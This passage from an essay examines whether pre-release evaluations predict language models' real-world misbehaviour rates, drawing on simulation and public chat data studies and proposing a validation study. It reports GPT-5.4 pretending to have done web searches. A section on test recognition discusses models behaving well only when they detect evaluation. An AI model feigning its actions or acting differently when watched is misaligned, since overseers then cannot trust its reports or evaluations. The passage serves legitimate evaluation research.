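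Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and model, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high partly because some misbehaviours are always much more common than others. A forecast that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model was about as accurate overall as the simulation. The simulation beat that forecast on 11 of 20 misbehaviours, though it did better on those whose rates had changed substantially.

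The largest error involved GPT-5.4 using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, rather than to changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

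Outsiders can do something similar with public data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates of misbehaviour were typically within a factor of three of the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. Errors were about 37 times larger for the misbehaviours most connected with tools and long tasks, which the old conversations rarely involve.

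Even a representative sample can miss a rare behaviour. If it occurs once in 10,000 queries, 900 test queries have about a 9% chance of revealing it, while 90,000 queries in use will almost certainly produce it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimated how likely each test query was to produce the behaviour, even if it hadn't done so yet, and extrapolated from the riskiest ones. Forecasts made from 900 queries for 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases. But the queries were machine-written, and the method assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, which isn't true of labelled film reviews and customers' questions.

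In Anthropic's *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Claude models to analyse 700,000 real conversations from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 that called for judgement rather than mainly facts, and identified 3,307 values in Claude's replies. The values depended heavily on the task. For example, "healthy boundaries" was especially common in relationship advice. They didn't test a prediction made in advance, but the same kind of analysis could supply the shares that the carry-over formula needs.

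None of these studies probed models with demonstrations. (The previous section's forecasts of harmful answers to ordinary user requests concerned the effects of fine-tuning.) The success of OpenAI's simulation is evidence for tests made from real conversations, but not for tests made from labelled examples.

### When a prompt looks like a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises that someone is testing it. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own behaviour came from tests or real use. It classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The signs of a test were mostly obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

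A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unless prompted. In tests designed to tempt models into scheming, 26.8% of cases had written reasoning in which GPT-5.2 mentioned that it was being evaluated. Its reasoning never mentioned this in the ordinary ability tests, even though almost all of them were recognisable as tests.

A prompt of sixteen reviews labelled 0 or 1 looks much more like an exam than a conversation, so a capable model could probably recognise most in-context probes as tests. This may not matter for a choice between sentiment and topic, since neither answer looks like misbehaviour. It matters much more for probes of honesty or sycophancy, where the model can often infer which answer the tester wants. A low score for dishonesty or sycophancy might then mean that the model behaves well when observed, as if it followed the rule "be honest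 while someone is checking".

### Which biases, and which models

Si and colleagues warn against extrapolating their results to protected social attributes, and recommend evaluating fairness directly before deploying a model. In their toxicity experiments, the rival features included mentions of gender, sexuality, religion or race. Scores near 50% in these experiments aren't evidence of fairness, because a model could get the same score while labelling half the comments by their mention of race.

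Akata and colleagues' caution about conversations with users also applies to work on an unfamiliar coding task. They tested only fairly small open models, compressed to run faster, which further widens the gap between their results and real use.

This is typical of the field. Tracing a bias to its source requires open models, so most researchers study models weaker than the assistants most people use. A stronger model may notice features that a weaker one misses, follow instructions better, or recognise more often that it is being tested. In the system-prompt experiments, the effect of position grew with model size, so we can't assume that biases fade as models improve.

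### A study that would settle the question

Users sometimes write underspecified demonstrations by accident. For example, a user might tag six customer emails as "urgent" or "not urgent" and ask an assistant to tag the rest. In those six, the urgent ones are all angry and about billing, and the others are all polite and about something else. The remaining emails include a polite one about billing and an angry one about a late delivery. The assistant has to choose between tone and subject, as in the film and restaurant reviews, but here its choice affects someone's work.

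A developer could build a study around such requests. Before releasing a model, researchers would run ambiguous probes that pit tone against subject, and do the same for several other pairs of rules, using many sets of demonstrations. They would take the share of each kind of request from earlier logs, calculate the expected rates with the carry-over formula, and record these predictions along with the planned analysis. After release, graders who hadn't seen the predictions would pick out the ambiguous requests in a random sample of real conversations and note which rule each reply followed.

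Estimating a rate near 50% to within five points takes about 385 ambiguous requests, or about 7,700 conversations if 5% of them contain one. The number of models is a more serious limit than the number of conversations. With ten models, a correlation of 0.6 between probe scores and real rates has a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the study would need to include many more models or combine several biases. Biases measured in the same model aren't fully independent, and the analysis would have to allow for that.

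The probe should also have to outperform forecasts that are easier to make, such as the previous model's rate of the behaviour, which was hard to improve on with OpenAI's simulation, or the new model's behaviour when it answers old conversations. If the probe adds nothing to these forecasts, a developer with conversation logs has no practical reason to run it, even if its scores correlate with real behaviour.

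The researchers should spread their sample over several weeks. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the system prompt. If the researchers compared their predictions with data from a single week, they could mistake such a change for a failure of the probe.
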